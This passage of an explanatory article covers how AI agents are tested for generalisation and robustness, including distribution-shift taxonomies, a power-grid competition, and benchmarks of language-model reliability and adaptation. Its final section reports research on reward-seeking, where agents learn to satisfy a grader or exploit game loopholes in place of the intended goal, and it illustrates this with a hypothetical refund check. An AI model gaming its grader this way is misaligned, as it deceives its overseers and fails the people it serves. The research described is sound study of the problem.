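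Success would have been easier to interpret than failure. If an agent had completed every feasible week with the 32% mix, that would have shown that those weeks were not too hard, and it would have been good evidence that the agent could extrapolate at least slightly.

### Which part of the environment changed?

An agent that copes with every energy mix might still fail if its meters give wrong readings. Wibowo and colleagues propose a way to describe such differences. They divide one step of interaction between an agent and its environment into five components, any of which can change:

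- The initial state is the situation at the start of an episode, including the layout.
- The observation mechanism turns the state of the environment into what the agent observes.
- The policy implementation is the way the trained policy runs, for example with less precise numbers on a cheaper chip.
- The transition dynamics determine what happens after each action.
- The reward mechanism determines the reward for each step.

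The taxonomy also divides changes into three interaction regimes by when they occur: between training and testing, during continuing operation, or both. An agent that adapts to a new test environment only through its memory still belongs to the first regime. Five components and three regimes give 15 cells in which to test an agent.

A shift occurs only if the rule that generates the data changes, for instance if obstacles that always moved one cell per step start to move at random. As long as they keep moving one cell per step, every step looks different but the rule stays the same, so the new data don't count as a shift.

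Wibowo and colleagues argue that robustness to a change in one component does not establish robustness to a change in another. Their own evidence is the Gridworld experiment in which DQN coped best when the obstacles began to move and PPO when the view shifted. They also reanalysed results from RL-ViGen, an earlier benchmark of visual changes. The table shows success rates for four methods on tasks with a simulated robot hand, under the harder version of each change:

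| Method | Training | New colours (initial state) | Moving background and lights (transition dynamics) | New camera position (observation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRL3 | 90% | 0% | 1% | 22% |
| SGQN | 89% | 32% | 32% | 51% |
| PIE-G | 86% | 60% | 56% | 16% |
| SRM | 67% | 37% | 34% | 13% |

Of these methods, PIE-G did best when the colours or the background changed, and SGQN did best when the camera moved. VRL3 had the highest success rate in training but almost always failed when the colours changed. The training figures are approximate because the researchers read them off published graphs, but the differences are far too large for this to matter much.

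An agent that handles one change to a component can still fail when the same component changes in another way. The taxonomy treats both weather and road layout as part of the initial state. In a driving simulator, a method called SVEA had a return of about 90 in training and 98 in mildly different weather, but only 3.3 on new road layouts with roundabouts and tunnels. Another method, DrQ, had the lowest training return of the seven methods, 38, but the highest on the new roads, 16.

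Researchers test some components more often than others. Wibowo and colleagues classified 11 studies, none of which changed the observation mechanism or the policy implementation, but they chose the studies as illustrations, not as a representative sample. Kirk and colleagues counted 55 environments suitable for testing generalisation. Of these, 76% could vary the state, but only 35% could vary the dynamics. Kirk and colleagues say this is because rearranging objects or changing how they look is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

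### The two tracks in the taxonomy

Wibowo and colleagues did not classify the power-grid competition. Applying their definitions to changes between training and testing gives this result:

| Component | Robustness track | Adaptability track |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Only the selection of weeks | New energy mixes |
| Transition dynamics | Only the selection of weeks | New energy mixes |
| Observation mechanism | Not tested | Not tested |
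| Policy implementation | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reward mechanism | Not tested | Not tested |

Neither track tested the other two regimes, because the rules of the environment stayed the same during each week and the agents were already finished. Together, the tracks covered 2 of the 15 cells.

The energy mix appears in two rows because it affects both production at the start of the week and how production changes afterwards. This classification is partly a matter of definition, because each week is a prepared series of production and consumption. If the whole series were treated as part of the initial state, a new mix would change only that state.

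The opponent is not in the table because it attacked by the same rule in training and testing. An attack was like an obstacle that always moves in the same way for an agent that had trained against it. For zenghsh3, which came from the earlier competition without an opponent, the same attacks were a change in the transition dynamics. Which cell a test belongs in therefore depends on how the agent trained as well as on the test.

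The taxonomy classifies shifts, so it also has no category for how well an agent handles disturbances it has trained on. Surviving the sudden loss of a major line is an achievement even if the agent has practised it thousands of times. An agent's robustness to familiar disturbances and its ability to handle new conditions need separate descriptions.

The reward row is empty because the organisers did not set out to test a change of reward, although teams chose their own training rewards. Baidu, for instance, trained its agent simply to survive as long as possible, while the organisers scored the cost of running the grid.

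Filling more cells would not be hard. The false measurements that Tjhay and colleagues fed to a grid agent test the observation mechanism. Running the trained network with less precise numbers would test the policy implementation. The organisers could test a change during operation by altering the energy mix halfway through a long run while the agent keeps learning.

### Several changes at once

Good scores on separate tests don't show how an agent will perform when the changes occur together. Suppose an agent completes 90% of weeks with the opponent under a familiar mix, and 90% of weeks with a new mix but no opponent. If the causes of failure were independent, it would complete 81% of weeks with both. The true figure could be much lower, because the combination can create new problems. For example, losing a certain line might be harmless unless the new mix relies on it to carry a lot of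 wind power. The competition could not detect this because neither track combined attacks with new mixes.

*Factor-Aware Mixture-of-Experts with Pretrained Encoder for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) directly tests combinations of changed factors on nine robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. Each task has five test environments, in which one, two, three, four or all five factors change. The main results average the five environments, so they don't show how the success rate varies with the number of changed factors. For example, success rates of 90%, 85%, 70%, 30% and 5% would give the same average as 56% in every environment.

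Five environments also cover only a small part of the possible combinations of changes. If each of five factors can either change or stay the same, there are 31 combinations with at least one change, and more if the size of each change can vary. A designer therefore has to choose the combinations that matter most. For a power grid, high wind together with a lost line would be an obvious choice.

### From the simulator to a real grid

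Kirk and colleagues treat moving from simulation to a real system as another change of context, in which all the training contexts are simulated and all the test contexts are real. The starting conditions, observations and dynamics typically all change, while the reward probably stays the same. Training in many varied simulations makes it more likely that the real system resembles one of them, but a test in simulation cannot show whether it does.

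In the competition, the agent could observe the complete state of the grid at every step, and the network and the weeks were synthetic. Marot and colleagues do not claim that a good score would justify giving an agent control of a real grid. They came to regard such an agent as an assistant to human operators because the winning agent failed after an attack that a human could probably have handled.

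On a real grid, it can also be hard to tell what has changed. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left 70% of the time and has a camera that shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera image is mirrored. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time, so its first observations give no sign that two components have changed. It can discover the problem only by moving and noticing that the picture moves the wrong way.

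## How are these abilities tested in agents built on language models?

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers turn it into an agent by putting it inside a program called a harness, which converts the model's text into actions, such as a web search or a move in a game, and feeds the results back to the model. They train the model on a very large amount of text, then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

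The companies behind the leading models disclose little about either stage, so outsiders don't know the training distribution p_train(c). Without it, they can't calculate a generalisation gap or say whether a test requires interpolation or extrapolation. Often they can't even tell whether a task is unseen, because a near copy may have been in the training text. Keeping the tasks private helps, but testing a closed model usually means sending the tasks to the company that runs it.

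Zero-shot tests are also harder to define. The model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, but the model can use everything in its context window, the text it can take into account at once (yet another meaning of "context"), so an agent that has just read three error messages may already be adapting.

Researchers can partly avoid these problems by changing a task slightly and checking whether performance drops, since this comparison doesn't require the training data.

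### Repeating and rewording a question

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each of the exam's 136 question families has one original question and three variants with different names, clause order or layout but the same logic. The models answered every question six times, without tools.

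If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. This is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. The main reliability score multiplies the results for the four questions in a family, then averages over all families. A model that gets 23 of a family's 24 answers right therefore scores 96% on a single try but only 33% for reliability.

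| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at all four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

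The first five models, the best of the 18, scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Getting all 16 right is a demanding standard. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, and someone with that chance on each independent attempt would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not test people repeatedly or on the variants, so the actual human figure is unknown.

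Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do elementary tasks, because they solve almost every family of questions at least once in 16 attempts. This is a lenient test, since a model could pass it while failing three of a family's four versions every time. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right every time, so trying again hardly helped. Its failures came mostly from about 11 questions that it kept getting wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was much less consistent, with 83.6% right at least once and 52.6% right every time.

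These failures don't seem to come from missing skills either, because a model that failed one version usually solved the other three. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they mostly solved the other versions. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered one. Such errors would be expected if the familiar version was common in the training text.

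Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a test panel had got it wrong at least once, so the percentages do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. They found that 73% of wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which extra reasoning did little to fix. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its reliability rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

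### Faulty tools and changed interfaces

*Humanity's First Exam* consists of single questions, so it can't show what happens when something breaks halfway through a long task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested this with 15 models released up to mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which the agent handles customer requests for an airline. (They left out another 24 τ-bench tasks because of errors such as wrong answer keys.)

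| What they changed | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, five runs of each task | – | Success was inconsistent for all models |
| Tools failed | A request timed out, with faults set to a 20% probability | Little effect on most models |
| The interface changed | Dates had a new format, or data fields a new order | Little effect on most models |
| The wording changed | "End my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" | The effect varied widely between models |

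A tool failure resembles an opponent's attack in the power-grid competition, while a new interface resembles a new energy mix. Rabanser and colleagues count handling either one as robustness, as Gu and colleagues do for robots.

Surprisingly, agents coped better with broken tools than with a reworded request, but the faults may have been too mild. If each call to a tool has an independent 20% chance of failing, three attempts will all fail less than 1% of the time, so an agent that retries will rarely get stuck. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes agents meet in practice. They also excluded deliberate attacks. On the power grid, agents that withstood random disturbances often collapsed under learned ones.

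The robustness score is accuracy under the disturbance divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. Like the generalisation gap, it can make a poor agent look good, because an agent with 20% accuracy both normally and under the disturbance scores 1.

The consistency score has a similar limitation. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04, but five failures also give 1. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would score only 0.64 over many runs, so a low score does not necessarily mean that an agent usually fails.

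Rabanser and colleagues switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words where they could, but the same agent still succeeded in some runs of a task and failed in others. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, although accuracy rose considerably. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

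### Games without instructions

None of these tests requires the agent to learn much about a new environment. ARC-AGI-3, by the ARC Prize organisation, is a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The agent has to play to find out what its actions do, what the rules are and how to win. ARC-AGI-3 therefore tests adaptation in the strict sense, which the competition's adaptability track does not.

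The score depends on how many actions the agent needs as well as whether it completes the levels. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public tried the games before launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Exploratory actions count too, so unlike in Meta-World, an agent cannot practice without affecting its score.

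Scores rose very quickly during 2026:

| System | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Semi-private | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | 0.43% |
| GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| Tycho, a system built for these games | Public | 100% |

The first two results come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one common failure, these models understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole. The last result, from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, is not directly comparable with the first two because it uses public games, which anyone can study in advance.

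GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on how much the harness lets it remember. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned. In a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, its score never fell below 96.7%. The low scores in the standard harness therefore seem to come more from losing track of what the model had learned than from an inability to learn the rules.

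GPT-6 Astra, run at the highest reasoning setting with its reasoning preserved, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it could solve the games.

This is strong evidence of adaptation, because an agent probably could not play so efficiently without using what it had observed. It is unclear, however, how new the games were to the model. OpenAI could have trained it on the public games or on many others like them, much as the power-grid teams trained on the disclosed energy mixes. If so, the result would still show that the model can work out the rules of a new game of this type, but it would be weaker evidence that the model can adapt to unfamiliar types of problem.

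The games also have fixed rules and no chance events, so they do not test robustness to disturbances. ARC Prize points out that the games lack real-world complexity and does not consider the result proof of general intelligence.

### Training on one rule and testing on another

Researchers can control the difference between training and test conditions if they do the last part of the training themselves. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) did this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that anyone can download and train further. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it produces its own answers and receives rewards for correct ones. After some initial SFT, they continued training with either RL or more SFT, using equal amounts of computing power for each.

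One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For example, a jack, a king and two twos make 24 as 10 + 10 + 2 + 2 under the training rule, but as 11 + 13 + 2 − 2 under the test rule. The other task was finding the way through city streets, where the model gave compass directions in training and had to switch to "left" and "right" in the test.

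The researchers also changed what the model saw while keeping the rules the same. It trained on black cards and faced red ones, or trained on routes in New York and faced routes in other cities. These are the results under the changed conditions:

| Task | Change | Before further training | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | Rule | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
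| Cards, shown as pictures | Rule | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | Rule | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with pictures | Rule | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards, shown as pictures | Colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation, with pictures | City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

RL improved performance in every case, while more SFT made it worse. But under the new card rule, the model still failed about 85% of the time after RL. The navigation figures for the rule change are percentages of correct steps, not of completed routes. If each step is right 91.8% of the time, independently of the others, the model completes a ten-step route only 42% of the time. The large gain in new cities may rest on very few routes, since the three percentages match 3, 14 and 2 out of 18.

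The test also allowed some adaptation, because the model could revise its answer after a checking program marked it right or wrong. Performance under the new card rule improved by 6 percentage points when RL used up to ten checks, compared with half a point when it used one. The instructions included the new rule, so the model did not have to discover it, as an agent must in ARC-AGI-3.

Chu and colleagues also found limits to RL. In the card game, RL failed completely without SFT first, because the model's answers were too disorganised to earn rewards. When the model had been given far too much SFT, RL could not restore its performance under the new rule. The paper's title therefore overstates the contrast between SFT and RL, at least for this model.

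Later work suggests that the choice of training examples also matters. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalises better, but proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap. It also cites research in which SFT on another model's answers matched or beat RL, particularly for relatively small models.

### When a skill transfers but the goal does not

An agent can perform well in new conditions and still pursue the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the CoinRun agent that ran to the right instead of collecting the coin.

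Something similar could happen with a customer-service agent. Suppose a grading program used in training checks whether the company's records show a refund. One agent learns to get customers their money, and another learns to do whatever passes the check. The two behave alike, even with new customers and new airlines, unless the record can be changed without paying anyone. Even then, the second agent gets full marks if the same program grades the test. To tell the agents apart, a tester needs cases where their goals conflict and a measure of success that does not depend on the grading program.

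This problem might become more common as training becomes more varied. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during RL. They predict that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One of these is reward-seeking, which means working out what will be rewarded and doing that.

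Suppose training consists of 10,000 episodes divided evenly among the environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets practice in 1,000 episodes if there are ten environments, but in only ten episodes if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere can earn rewards in all 10,000 episodes either way, so variety gives it an advantage over such tricks. Desirable strategies that work everywhere, such as reading the instructions carefully, gain this advantage too. Varied training should therefore help behaviour transfer, but it does not ensure that the agent learns the goal its developers intended.

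An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. The underlying mechanism also has some experimental support. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracked activity patterns inside a model as it trained on school mathematics problems. The direction in which a pattern changed was associated with whether it initially correlated with reward. But the experiment lasted only 20 updates and did not vary the number of environments, so it does not test the prediction about variety.

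Evidence on whether RL makes real models seek reward is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of a model from different stages of RL and used invented documents to teach each one that its grader favored different behavior from its users or developers. They then observed whose preferences it tried to satisfy. Apollo Research, which carried out the study with OpenAI, concludes that RL can increase reward-seeking as training goes on. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports a related problem in four games with deliberate loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to.

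But vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to reproduce the result of Højmark and colleagues with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. This was a small course project, and it is unclear whether the results differ because of the models, their training or the details of the test. The attempt was possible only because Olmo 3's developers documented its training thoroughly and published versions from before and after RL.
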